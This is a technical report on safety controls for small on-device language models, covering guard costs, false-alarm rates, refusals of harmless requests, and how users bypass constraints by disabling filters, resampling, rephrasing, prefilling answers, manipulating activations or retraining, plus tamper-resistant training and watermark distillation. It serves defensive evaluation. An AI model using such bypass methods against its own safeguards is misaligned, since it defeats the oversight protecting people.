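*Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) estimates that pairing a model with a guard doubles the resources needed, presumably because its guards are about as large as the models they check. It instead proposes training a soft prompt, a short series of numerical vectors that the runtime adds to the user's input. The soft prompt makes the model behave more like the pair. It added less than 1% to memory and less than 10% to computation across four model architectures, with measurements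 on Snapdragon phones.

### Why extra candidates cost more for one user

The chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token. With only one user, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. If a laptop can read 100 GB a second and the weights take up 2 GB, each token takes at least 20 milliseconds, so the model can produce at most 50 tokens a second.

Checking the value filter's first candidate adds almost no computation, because the model has to process the chosen token anyway before it can predict the next one. But if the filter rejects that token, the runtime must process others to get their hidden states. Checking 39 more candidates one at a time would take 39 passes, or 780 milliseconds, for a single token of the answer. If the runtime checks them together, it reads the weights only once more, but the chip must still do the arithmetic for each distinct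 token. A phone or laptop has much less arithmetic capacity to spare than a data-centre chip.

A busy server also has the advantage of handling many users in the same pass. It can add one user's extra candidates to a pass it is already making for other users, so it reads the weights once for all of them. On a laptop, the only user has to wait for the whole extra pass.

Einbinder and colleagues measured their filter's speed on NVIDIA H200 data-centre chips. With up to 40 candidates per token, Mistral 7B generated 68.9 tokens a second at a false intervention target of 5%, and 44.7 at a target of 85%, where the filter rejects far more tokens. They don't report the speed of ordinary sampling, so the total slowdown is unclear.

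The number of candidates made less difference. At a target of 45%, going from 10 to 80 candidates cut the speed from 62.9 to 56.5 tokens a second, with no clear effect on safety or helpfulness. A developer working on a laptop should therefore start with 10.

### Published speed figures

Few published figures come from consumer devices. *LiteLMGuard* (2025), which describes a prompt filter for small models, gives one of the clearest. The filter took 100 to 160 milliseconds per prompt on several smartphones, with an average of about 135. The table compares this with figures for the methods in earlier sections.

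| Method and protected model | Hardware | Without control | With control |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferenceGuard with critic, Alpaca-7B | V100 | 1.1 s per answer | 71 s |
| InferenceGuard with critic, Beaver-7B | V100 | 1.2 s per answer | 39 s |
| Best-of-500 with budget, Alpaca-7B | V100 | 1.1 s per answer | 145 s |
| Value filter, Mistral 7B | H200 | Not reported | 44.7–68.9 tokens a second |
| Gradient-Controlled Decoding, Llama 2 7B | V100 | 86.6 ms to first token | 99.9 ms |
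| TrajGuard, Vicuna 7B | Not named in main text | – | 5.2 ms more per token |
| Llama Guard 3, Vicuna 7B | Not named in main text | – | 38.5 ms more per token |
| SafeDecoding, Llama 2 7B | Not named in main text | 1 (time per token) | 1.03 |
| Speculative method, Llama 2 7B | Not named in main text | 1 (time per token) | 0.89 |
| *LiteLMGuard* | Smartphones | – | About 135 ms more per prompt |
| *MobileGrail*, 2-billion-parameter guard | Snapdragon 8 Elite | – | 4.70 s per check (median) |

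The only results from consumer devices are for separate guards. The figures for token-level control and search come from data-centre chips or from hardware that the main text of the paper doesn't name.

The search methods slow their base models the most. With Alpaca, best-of-500 took about 130 times as long as ordinary sampling, and InferenceGuard took about 65 times as long. At that ratio, a laptop that normally answers in 15 seconds would take about 16 minutes with InferenceGuard. The real wait could be longer, because the search works on 128 continuations at a time and a laptop can do less work in parallel than a V100.

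At the same power, an answer that takes 65 times as long would also use 65 times as much of a phone's battery. Suppose an ordinary answer takes ten seconds at 5 watts, which is 50 joules. That is about 0.1% of a 15 watt-hour battery, which holds 54,000 joules. The slower answer would use about 6%, so about 17 of them would empty the battery. This is only a rough estimate, because Ji and colleagues report time but not energy.

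Gradient-Controlled Decoding seems to add little delay by comparison, increasing Llama 2's time to first token by 13 milliseconds. This is surprisingly short, since the method calculates two gradients and calculating one normally takes more work than reading the prompt. Chiniya and colleagues acknowledge it also needs extra memory but don't say how much.

The TrajGuard figures mix per-request and per-token delay. Liu and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to check each prompt once, but they report its delay per token of the answer, so the same check looks faster when the answer is longer. TrajGuard's own delay varies with the request, because it called its judge for 6% of ordinary instructions but made about one call for every two sensitive questions.

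*COGNIT-Guard* (2026) notes that many guards that generate text are substantially slower than lightweight classifiers. The guards in *MobileGrail* write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Training them to write less cut the average delay by 19.4%, but false positives rose to 14.3%. If the faster guard checked every step of a ten-step task, it would still add about 47 seconds.

### Recovering speed with speculative decoding

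Speculative decoding, the drafting technique that Wang and colleagues build on, can save time by producing several tokens for each reading of the large model's weights. Compared with the undefended models, their method took 8% less time per token on Vicuna 7B, 11% less on Llama 2 7B and 29% less on Llama 2 13B.

It also had little effect on everyday answers. Llama 2 7B's helpfulness fell from 4.15 to 4.08 on a five-point scale, while SafeDecoding lowered it to 3.87.

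This is the best speed result for any of the decoding methods, but the comparison favours it because the undefended models generated one token at a time. Speculative decoding without the safety rules might be even faster, since the rules change which drafted tokens the system accepts. A fair test would compare speculative decoding with and without the control.

The gain may be smaller on phones. The draft model has 1.1 billion parameters, about a twelfth as many as Llama 2 13B but more than a quarter as many as a 4-billion-parameter model. Drafting for the smaller model would take up more of the total time, and the draft model would need about another 0.55 GB of memory at four bits per parameter.

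### False alarms when dangerous requests are rare

A filter with a low false positive rate can still be wrong almost every time it stops a request. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the filter catches 73% of dangerous requests but also stops 2% of harmless ones. For 100,000 requests, this gives:

| | Requests | Stopped | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 73 | 27 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 1,998 | 97,902 |

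The filter stops 2,071 requests, and only 73 of them are dangerous. About 3.5% of its stops are correct.

These assumed rates are close to the average results for Gradient-Controlled Decoding on ToxicChat, where Chiniya and colleagues report a recall of 72.67% and false alarms equal to 2.54% of all prompts, or about 2.7% of the harmless ones. But 366 of the 5,083 prompts in ToxicChat (7.2%) were attacks. At that rate, about 74% of the prompts that the example filter flagged would be attacks. The percentage would be far lower in ordinary use, where attacks are a much smaller share of requests.

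The share of stops that are correct can be even lower when the protected model is smaller. With Qwen3 1.7B, the method had 77% recall and a 23.9% false positive rate. If 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, only about 0.3% of its stops would be correct. For half of all stops to be correct under the same assumption and at 73% recall, the filter could stop at most about one in 1,370 harmless requests.

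Nobody knows what share of requests to local models is dangerous, partly because no provider sees the requests. A developer should repeat the calculation for several plausible shares instead of relying on the precision measured on a test set.

### Languages the developer did not test

A control that works well in English may block more harmless requests in other languages, or miss more harmful ones. The evidence is limited. Chiniya and colleagues warn that their method may be sensitive to language because it relies on 20 fixed English example prompts, but they don't measure the effect. Saffron-1 gives a more concrete reason for concern because it bans many non-English tokens.

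In the TrajGuard experiments, multilingual jailbreaks succeeded 21% to 38% of the time with no defence, 8% to 11% with Llama Guard 3 and 1% to 3% with TrajGuard. Those tests did not measure how often the filters stopped harmless requests. A developer would need to measure this separately in each language the model supports, using prompts that fluent speakers have checked.

### Why honest users switch the control off

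The figure of 3.5% correct stops is an average across users, and someone who never makes a dangerous request gets none. At 20 requests a day and a 2% false positive rate, that person would get a wrongful refusal every two or three days. Gradient-Controlled Decoding, for example, refused a harmless question about how to ask a roommate to move out without hurting their feelings.

The control also makes honest users wait longer and uses more of their device's memory and battery, while most of the benefit goes to other people, such as the targets of fraud. A hosted provider can keep the control on anyway, but on a personal device the user can switch it off and immediately get a faster model that refuses less often. This is a reasonable choice for someone with no harmful intent.

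Each user who removes the filter reduces the protection. If 60% of users keep a filter that catches 73% of dangerous requests, and both groups are equally likely to make such requests, it catches about 44% of them overall. The real share is probably lower, because people with harmful plans have the strongest reason to remove the filter. Honest users who find it annoying may also unintentionally help them by creating demand for simple removal instructions and ready-made versions without the filter.

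Some people, such as parents setting up a child's tablet or companies putting an assistant on staff laptops, will accept the drawbacks because they want the protection. For everyone else, developers should favour controls that users barely notice. A modest filter that adds a tenth of a second may prevent more harm than a search that takes a minute, because more people will leave the filter on.

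## Test the control against a user who controls sampling

Anyone who downloads a model can control both its input and how its output is chosen, so they can remove the filter. The jailbreak tests described so far don't measure this risk, because the attacker influenced only the input while the researchers' software still chose the output.

### Why the guarantee stays with the sampler

A decoding constraint runs alongside the model and doesn't change its weights. A user who loads those weights in a runtime without the constraint gets the base model's safety rate, whatever has been proved about the constrained model.

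For example, Einbinder and colleagues prove a "safety floor" for value-filtered decoding. With exact values, the chance of a safe ending stays at or above the threshold c throughout an answer. But the proof covers only text that the filtered sampler can reach. An ordinary sampler can pick a token the filter would have removed, and the floor doesn't apply to anything written after that.

InferenceGuard makes a model safer without modifying its weights, which Ji and colleagues present as an advantage. But a user who runs the model without the search software loses all the added safety. The share of answers within the harm budget then falls from 91% to 29% for Alpaca-7B and from 100% to 76% for Beaver-7B-v3. Beaver still does fairly well because its safety training is in the weights.

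Even these lower figures are for a user who only leaves out the constraint. Someone who tries to get harmful output from the model can get more of it than the base rate suggests.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, make the same point about every safety tool outside the model. They think input and output filters can be very valuable to release alongside open weights, but say users can trivially disable them. They therefore leave filters out of their list of safeguards that matter specifically for open-weight models.

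### What survives at each level of control

The four levels of control introduced at the start of this report (prompt, sampler, runtime and weights) affect the constraint and the model's trained refusals differently:

| What the user controls | Decoding constraint or filter | Refusals trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Stays on | Stay, though some jailbreaks get past them |
| Sampler settings | Stays on, but its calibration may no longer hold | Stay, though repeated draws get past some of them |
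| Runtime code | Survives only if the user keeps it | Stay in the file, but the user can interfere with the model's internal activity |
| Weights | Survives only if the user keeps it | Survive only until the user retrains them away |

The results in the earlier sections are a reasonable guide when the user controls only the prompt, but they become less reliable once the user can also change the sampler's settings. A value function has to estimate the chance of a safe ending, which depends on the temperature. In the shop example at the start, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 made the least likely token about five times as likely. A value network trained at one temperature may therefore misjudge answers written at another, and the calibrated limit on false interventions may fail. A developer who lets users choose the temperature should calibrate at several temperatures or restrict the range.

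A user who controls the runtime can remove the constraint entirely. They can also alter the calculations inside the model as it runs, weakening its refusals without changing the weights file. At the last level, Casper and colleagues argue that enough retraining on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. The most a developer can hope for is to increase the amount of retraining and data needed, which is the aim of defences trained into the weights.

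### Repeated draws

A user can defeat some refusals without any technical skill, by asking the same question again. Suppose each answer to a certain request has a 1% chance of being harmful, and the draws are independent. The chance that 100 answers are all safe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. In general, for a failure rate p and N draws, it is

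1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each draw has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous output, the chance of getting at least one passes 50% after 69 draws and 95% after 299. A developer who tested the request once would have a 99% chance of seeing no problem.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tried this on five safety-trained models, using 313 harmful questions from the public StrongREJECT test and no jailbreaks. They collected one greedy answer to each question, then drew 10,000 answers at a temperature of 1. The table gives the share of questions that produced at least one harmful answer.

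| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B look equally safe in the first column but differ by ten points in the second. Both eventually gave harmful answers to most of the questions, while Phi-4 and Olmo 3 7B did so for fewer than half.

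A language model judged all these answers, with 10,000 draws per question. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of questions with only safe answers would still appear to fail. Olmo's total of 17.9% suggests that the judge did better than this, wrongly flagging at most about one Olmo answer in 50,000, assuming false alarms were spread evenly. False alarms therefore probably don't explain most of the Llama and Qwen results, unless the judge found those models' answers harder to assess.

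Generating this many answers at home is slow but possible. Willison got 20 tokens a second from a 27-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 10,000 answers of 300 tokens each would take about 42 hours, and a smaller model would be faster.

The 63% figure also assumes that every request has the same failure rate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the rate vary between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The table shows the share of requests that produce at least one harmful answer in three invented sets of requests, each with an average failure rate of 1%. The middle column uses a beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9.

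| Draws per request | All requests fail 1% of the time | Rates vary | One request in 100 always fails, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 21.7% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 37.3% | 1% |

Sampling one response per request isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Feng and colleagues show that, for a large number of attempts N, the share of requests on which no attack has succeeded shrinks in proportion to N^−α, so a developer can estimate α from a small test and project the result to more attempts. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate after 1,000. The paper gives two figures for the average error, 1.25 and 1.66 percentage points, both far below the 12.04 points of a simpler method. The projection applies only to the kind of requests and attack used in the small test.

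Angell and colleagues reduce the work another way, with importance sampling. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful text more often, then correct for the alteration by counting each harmful answer x as p(x)/q(x). Here p is the answer's probability under the original model and q is its probability under the copy. The estimate is the sum of these ratios divided by the number of draws.

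Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 draws, and the copy gives it once in ten. In 500 draws, the copy should produce it about 50 times. Each occurrence counts as 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, for a total of 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of 0.0001. A tester who drew 500 times from the original model instead would have a 95% chance of never seeing the answer.

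The chance of a harmful answer also depends on how a request is worded. When Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each question 25 times without trying to evade refusals, that chance often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question, the worst rephrasing raised Qwen2.5 7B's rate of harmful answers from 0.02% to 45%. A test should therefore include several phrasings of each request as well as many draws.

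### A test protocol

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers assess the range of modified versions that users might make, instead of a single finished product. It also calls for audits with full access to the weights and internal states. For a small model with a decoding constraint, a sound test has four steps:

1. **Fix the user's powers and budget.** The developer states which level of control the user has, how many attempts they make per request, and how much computing time and training data they can use.
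2. **Compare versions of the same model.** Testers run the same requests with the constraint on, with the constraint off, and after tampering. The quantisation and the judge stay the same throughout.
3. **Check that the weakened model is still capable.** Every version also takes a test of ordinary skills, because a damaged model may agree to a harmful request and then write nonsense.
4. **Report the worst case and the average.** The worst case shows what the most successful attempt achieved. The average gives some idea of how hard a user would have to look for it.

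Comparing the model with the constraint on and off measures the constraint's effect for users who keep it. For a developer deciding whether to release the weights, the results after users tamper with the constraint matter more.

The test should give the attacker a realistic budget. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile retraining, while outside testers found that the best defence resisted several hundred. Developers should therefore let someone else choose the attacks.

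### Measuring the safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety gap as the difference in a model's dangerous capability with and without its safeguards. The paper measures this gap for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

Measuring dangerous capability directly would require a set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, which would itself be dangerous to publish. Dombrowski and colleagues instead multiply two separate measurements:

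effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

Compliance is the share of questions the model tries to answer from a set of 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Accuracy is the share it gets right of nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions on related knowledge. The software reads the model's most likely choice from its token probabilities, so accuracy reflects the model's knowledge even when it would refuse to answer.

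For Llama 3 on biology, the original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the weakened models with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed between the two versions, and ranged from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to 85% for the largest. These two models would score 0.03 and 0.04 at 5% compliance, and so look equally harmless, but 0.52 and 0.81 at 95%. A test with the safeguards on would miss nearly all of this difference. Dombrowski and colleagues found little public evidence that leading open-weight developers had tested their models any other way.

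The formula probably makes the smallest models look more dangerous than they are. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing. After a standard correction for guessing, 55% accuracy becomes 40% and 85% becomes 80%, so the small model knows about half as much as the large one on this test. Dombrowski and colleagues also concede that a model may do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones used in their place. The compliance result is more reliable than the combined score, and it shows that the safeguards mostly suppressed knowledge without removing it.

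### Capability after tampering

*TamperBench* applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which have extra defences. Two kinds imitate an honest developer who retrains a model on harmless data, six retrain it with hostile intent, and one disturbs its internal activity while it runs. For every combination of model and tampering, the software tries 40 settings and keeps the one that gives the most harmful answers.

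A setting counts only if the model keeps at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Qwen3-8B scores 59% before tampering, so it must score at least about 53% afterward. When Hossain and colleagues dropped this rule and looked only for the most harmful answers, one kind of retraining cut the score to 18%, leaving a model that would agree to almost anything but might not be much help.

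Even with the rule in place, all 21 models had worst-case harm scores above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, which measures how willing, specific and convincing an answer is. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90.

These scores should be compared with each model's score before tampering. Mistral 7B's instruction-trained version already scored 0.64, so much of its final 0.90 reflects weak original safeguards. The exact values also depend on the test, since increases in the StrongREJECT score correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other safety tests. The worst case for each model is the highest of up to 360 results and may be partly luck, so a developer using this design should repeat the highest-scoring attempt on new requests.

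Two models can differ more on average than in their worst cases. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 across the hostile methods, compared with 0.84 for the version without its final stage of training, but their worst cases were closer, at 0.85 and 0.89. The extra training may make a user search a little longer, but it offers little protection once they find the best method.

A capability test is just as important for judging a defence. One defended version of Llama 3 8B lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before any tampering was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) found the same problem in a separate experiment in *TamperTest*. They retrained 11 models for 500 steps, tested them every 100 steps, multiplied safety by capability at each point, and added up the results.

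Multiplying safety by capability at each point in the retraining, instead of multiplying their averages, prevents a misleading score. A model could be perfectly safe but useless for the first half of the retraining, then fully capable but unsafe for the second half. Its average safety and average capability would both be 0.5, which multiply to 0.25. Its score at every point would be zero, which better describes a model that was never both safe and useful.

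The defended Llama had an average safety score of 0.917 but came last of the 11 models because its average capability was only 0.144. The safety score is also suspicious. Dahlgren and Muhamed define safety as the error rate on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, so the model answered about 8% correctly, while guessing among four options would give 25%. The model was probably failing to give valid answers, which is different from lacking dangerous knowledge.

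### Tampering without retraining

Most research on tampering focuses on retraining, but a user who controls the runtime has options that take less effort. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested three small models: Qwen3.5-9B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with safety built into its earliest training, and a version of Llama 3.2 1B with a safeguard meant to ruin the model if someone retrained it for harm. The researchers left the weights unchanged and manipulated only the models' prompts, the openings of their answers or their internal activity. Safeguards meant to resist harmful retraining remained brittle, and harmful answers increased substantially.

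The result makes sense for the Llama safeguard in particular, because that defence acts only when someone retrains the model.

*TamperBench* tested only one method of tampering with a model while it runs, and that method raised harm scores comparatively little in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Other methods that require the same level of control may work better. In the Safety Gap experiments, weakening refusals without any training left the quality of ordinary answers almost unchanged, while retraining usually lowered it by 10 to 30 percentage points. Tampering without training needs fewer resources, and it can also leave the user with a better model than retraining does.

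*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends testing at the level of prompts, internal activity and weights before release. A developer can start with the easiest attempts, such as switching the constraint off, rephrasing each request and sampling many answers. If a small model gives dangerous help under those conditions, the developer doesn't need a retraining experiment to know that the constraint won't contain it.

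## Build the constraint into the weights

A user can drop a sampler rule by switching to another runtime. A developer can make the rule harder to remove by training the model to behave as if the rule were always on. In this technique, called distillation, a "student" model learns to copy a "teacher", which here is the same model running with the rule. The result is an ordinary set of weights, so the rule works in any runtime, and removing it means changing the model.

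### Distilling a sampling rule

For any stretch of text, the constraint turns the base model's distribution over next tokens into a new distribution, q. The student starts as a copy of the base model and has its own distribution, p. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimise the average, over many texts and every position in them, of

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(i) log(q(i)/p(i))

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu et al., 2023) used this objective to train a sampling rule into Llama 2 7B. The training texts can be ordinary web pages, because the objective compares two distributions at each position and does not depend on which token comes next in the text.

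In the earlier example of "The shop opens on", a rule forbids "Monday", so the constrained distribution gives it zero probability. Before training, the student gives "Monday" 65.7%, and the target for each of the other tokens is 2.9 times its current probability. The divergence is therefore log 2.9, or about 1.07. Training lowers it by moving probability away from "Monday". Once "Monday" is down to 1% and the other tokens are in the right proportions, the divergence is 0.01.

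Gu and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which the constrained model writes texts, 640,000 in their case, and the student trains on them. This doesn't require a next-token distribution from the teacher, so it could also work for a search such as InferenceGuard, which chooses among whole blocks of text. At InferenceGuard's 71 seconds per answer for Alpaca-7B, generating 640,000 answers would take one V100 chip about 17 months. A developer with hundreds of chips could do it in days and would only have to do it once, while users would get answers at the model's normal speed.

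### What distillation gives up

The student can't reproduce a ban exactly, because the formula that turns logits into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, however low its logit. Training also does little to remove the small remaining probability of a forbidden token, since a 1% chance adds only 0.01 to the divergence. But if there is a 1% chance of a forbidden token at each of 100 points in an answer, the student will produce at least one in 63% of such answers.

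Distillation also makes the constraint harder for the developer to adjust. With value-filtered decoding, the developer can change the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 by editing one number, but after distillation the same change requires another training run and another large download for every user.

The mathematical guarantees don't carry over either, because they apply to the constrained distribution, which the student only approximates. Suppose the divergence averages 0.01 per token on text that the constrained model writes. Divergences add up along an answer, so the total for 300 tokens is 3. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event, such as a harmful answer, can differ between the two distributions by at most the square root of half the total divergence, which here is about 1.22. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so this limit is useless.

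The student can also make large errors on unusual prompts even when its average error is low. A jailbreak may look nothing like the training texts, in which case the student has not been trained to reproduce what the constraint would do.

### Watermarks in open weights

Researchers have already moved text watermarking from the sampler into the weights and measured how well it lasts there. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a detector recognise a model's output. In a widely used version from 2023, the sampler uses a secret key and the previous token to mark a quarter of the vocabulary as "green", then adds a fixed amount to the logits of the green tokens. Adding 2 multiplies the odds of choosing a green token by about 7.4, which raises a 25% chance to about 71%.

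The detector uses the same key to count green tokens. In 200 tokens of unmarked text it should find about 50, with a standard deviation of about 6, so a count of 100 would be overwhelming evidence of the watermark.

Gu and colleagues measured the watermark's strength by its p-value, the chance that unmarked text would look at least as strongly marked. The median was 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ with the rule in the sampler and 7 × 10⁻⁹ with the rule trained into the weights, which is weaker but still easy to detect. Both methods reduced text quality. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another model predicts the text, rose from 11.8 without a watermark to 16.5 with the rule in the sampler and 17.6 with the rule in the weights.

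A slightly more complicated rule was much harder to learn. When the green list depended on the previous two tokens instead of one, the median p-value after distillation was 0.1. Training for five times as long lowered it to 0.012. A safety rule may depend on the meaning of the whole conversation, but a model probably learns patterns of meaning more easily than the arbitrary patterns that a secret key produces.

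The distilled watermark withstood changes to the sampler. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 made it easier to detect, as did lowering top-p. Gu and colleagues tested only settings that make the output more predictable, so the effect of a high temperature is less clear.

Changes to the weights are a more serious problem. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested watermarks in Llama 2 7B after modifying the model in ways common among people who download models. The table gives the share of 200-token texts the detector recognised when it was set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts. GaussMark adds small random numbers, known to the developer, to some of the weights.

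| Change to the model | Distilled watermark | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits (NF4) | 98% | 97% |
| Half the weights set to zero (WANDA) | 100% | 97% |
| Equal blend with the unmarked model | 50% | 68% |
| 500 steps of retraining on mathematics | 75% | 69% |
| 500 steps of retraining on web text | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of retraining on web text | 22% | 29% |

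Each figure comes from only 100 texts, but the pattern is clear. Quantisation is designed to preserve the model's behaviour, so it preserves the watermark too. This helps with local use, where most people run a quantised copy. Retraining on ordinary text weakens the watermark, even when nobody is trying to remove it, because it makes the model's output more like ordinary text.

More distillation helps somewhat. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on the much older and smaller GPT-2, increasing the training data from about 40 million tokens to 9 billion. After 2,500 steps of retraining on web text, detection was 63% instead of 47%, at a 1% false alarm rate.

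### Editing the output layer

Some constraints can go into the weights without distillation. The last step in a language model multiplies its hidden state, h, by a large matrix, U, to produce the logits. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, add a second matrix, ΔW, so the logits become

(U + ΔW)h = Uh + ΔWh

The term ΔWh adds the watermark. Bakshi and colleagues build ΔW so that hidden states with similar meanings favour similar green lists, which helps the watermark survive paraphrasing. The developer publishes only the sum U + ΔW, so users have no separate watermarking component to delete.

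Controlled Decoding could in principle be built into a model's weights the same way. Multiplying a token's probability by exp(λV) is the same as adding λV to its logit. If one matrix could estimate the value of every next token from the hidden state, a developer could add λ times that matrix to U, and the model would reweight tokens exactly as the sampler did. However, a single matrix would probably estimate safety poorly, and Bakshi and colleagues tested the approach only with watermarks.

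*OpenStamp* detected at least 99.9% of watermarked text from Llama 2 7B with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and quantising the model to four bits made no measurable difference. After the model was trained on instructions and answers, *OpenStamp* still detected 100% of its news-style text but only 70% of its answers to instructions. Further retraining on web text weakened every watermark in the comparison, although *OpenStamp* lasted longest.

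The method also requires the developer to keep the original output layer private. Anyone who has it can restore it, so Bakshi and colleagues say the method doesn't work for models whose original weights are already public. The same problem affects any safeguard in the weights. If Alibaba released a tamper-resistant version of Qwen3.8-27B, people could keep using the version from August.

### Training against a simulated change

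Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, dealt with one kind of damage by including it in the training. Merging means averaging the weights of two or more models, which hobbyists do to combine their skills. At each training step, the software forms a temporary blend

αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

where θ is the student's weights, θ₀ is the unmarked model's weights and α is a random number between 0.1 and 1. It measures the KL divergence between the blend and the watermarked teacher, then updates θ to reduce it. The student therefore learns a watermark that still works after dilution.

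With one common merging method, detection improved by an average of 25 percentage points over standard distillation, and by as much as 51. It also improved with merging methods that the training hadn't simulated. But Scharff and colleagues found that, before any merging, retraining a model on a specialised subject cut detection in that subject from about 98% to between 15% and 25%.

A distilled safety rule would probably be less durable than these watermarks. A detector can still recognise a much weakened watermark because it adds up weak evidence over hundreds of tokens, whereas a weakened safety rule can fail on a single answer. Someone who wants harmful output will also keep retraining the model until the rule stops working, but most of these tests imitated honest users, who retrain models for other reasons.

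### Refusals after the first few tokens

Safety training normally teaches a model to refuse at the start of an answer. The SafeDecoding results showed that this helps little once a harmful answer has begun. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending safety alignment beyond the first few tokens of an answer.

One way to do this is to train on answers that begin badly and then recover. The developer takes a harmful request and the first k tokens of a harmful answer, then trains the model to continue with a refusal by minimising

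−log p(refusal | request, first k tokens of the harmful answer)

When k is zero, this is ordinary refusal training. Varying k teaches the model to stop at different points. Wang and colleagues trained TinyLlama on recoveries like these for their speculative method.

Even a modest chance of recovery adds up over a long answer. If a model has a 10% chance of breaking off at each of 20 sentences, it will complete a harmful answer only about 12% of the time. But a user who asks six times has a better than even chance of getting at least one complete answer.

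Small models seem to need this training most. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) started the answers of three Llama models with a cooperative opening. The share of harmful answers rose from 15% to 30% for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 16% to 37% for the 3-billion-parameter model, but only from 13% to 20% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

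The training can also damage other abilities. When Wang and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B directly for this behaviour, it lost most of its skill at school mathematics. A better mix of training data might avoid most of that loss, but a developer would have to test this.

### AntiDote

A model that recovers well can stop doing so after a user retrains it. Tamper-resistant training tries to prevent this by simulating the retraining in advance, much as Scharff and colleagues simulated merging. An earlier method, TAR, runs several steps of harmful retraining on a copy of the model, then adjusts the original so that a copy retrained the same way would still tend to refuse. This takes a lot of computation because every update to the model requires a new simulated attack.

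Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, in *AntiDote*, a paper from the AAAI conference of 2026, replace the simulated retraining with a second neural network. This adversary reads the model's internal activity as it processes a harmful request and produces a small patch to the weights that should make the model comply. Producing a patch takes far less time than retraining. The two networks then train in turns:

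1. The model stays fixed while the adversary learns to write more damaging patches.
2. The adversary stays fixed while the model learns to prefer the safe answer even with the patch applied.
3. The software removes the patch and trains the model on ordinary tasks, so that it stays useful.

In the second step, the model minimises

−log σ(s − h)

where s and h are the patched model's log-probabilities for the safe and harmful answers, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If s is 2 higher than h, the loss is about 0.13. If it is 2 lower, the loss is about 2.13. The adversary tries to push the difference the other way. For ordinary tasks, the objective includes a KL term that keeps the unpatched model close to the original, so utility and safety don't have to compete within the same calculation.

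Sanyal and colleagues tested this on ten models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They retrained each model on data that was 20% harmful, then measured the percentage of harmful answers. Booster was the strongest earlier defence in their comparison.

| Model | Standard training | TAR | Booster | AntiDote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.6B | 31.5% | 24.1% | 8.1% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% | 28.5% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
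| Aya Expanse 8B | 39.4% | 29.8% | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.2% | 33.0% | 13.5% | 9.8% |

The 78% reduction that the paper highlights on Gemma 3 27B is relative to standard training, and the reduction relative to Booster is 27%. The claim that AntiDote is consistently the safest also has exceptions. Booster did slightly better on Aya Expanse 8B, and when the retraining used school mathematics problems, Booster produced 6.5% harmful answers and AntiDote 8.8%. However, AntiDote had very little effect on ordinary ability, with an average accuracy of 66.4% on four standard tests, compared with 66.2% for standard training. It also needed just three workstation graphics cards, so developers of small models could afford it.

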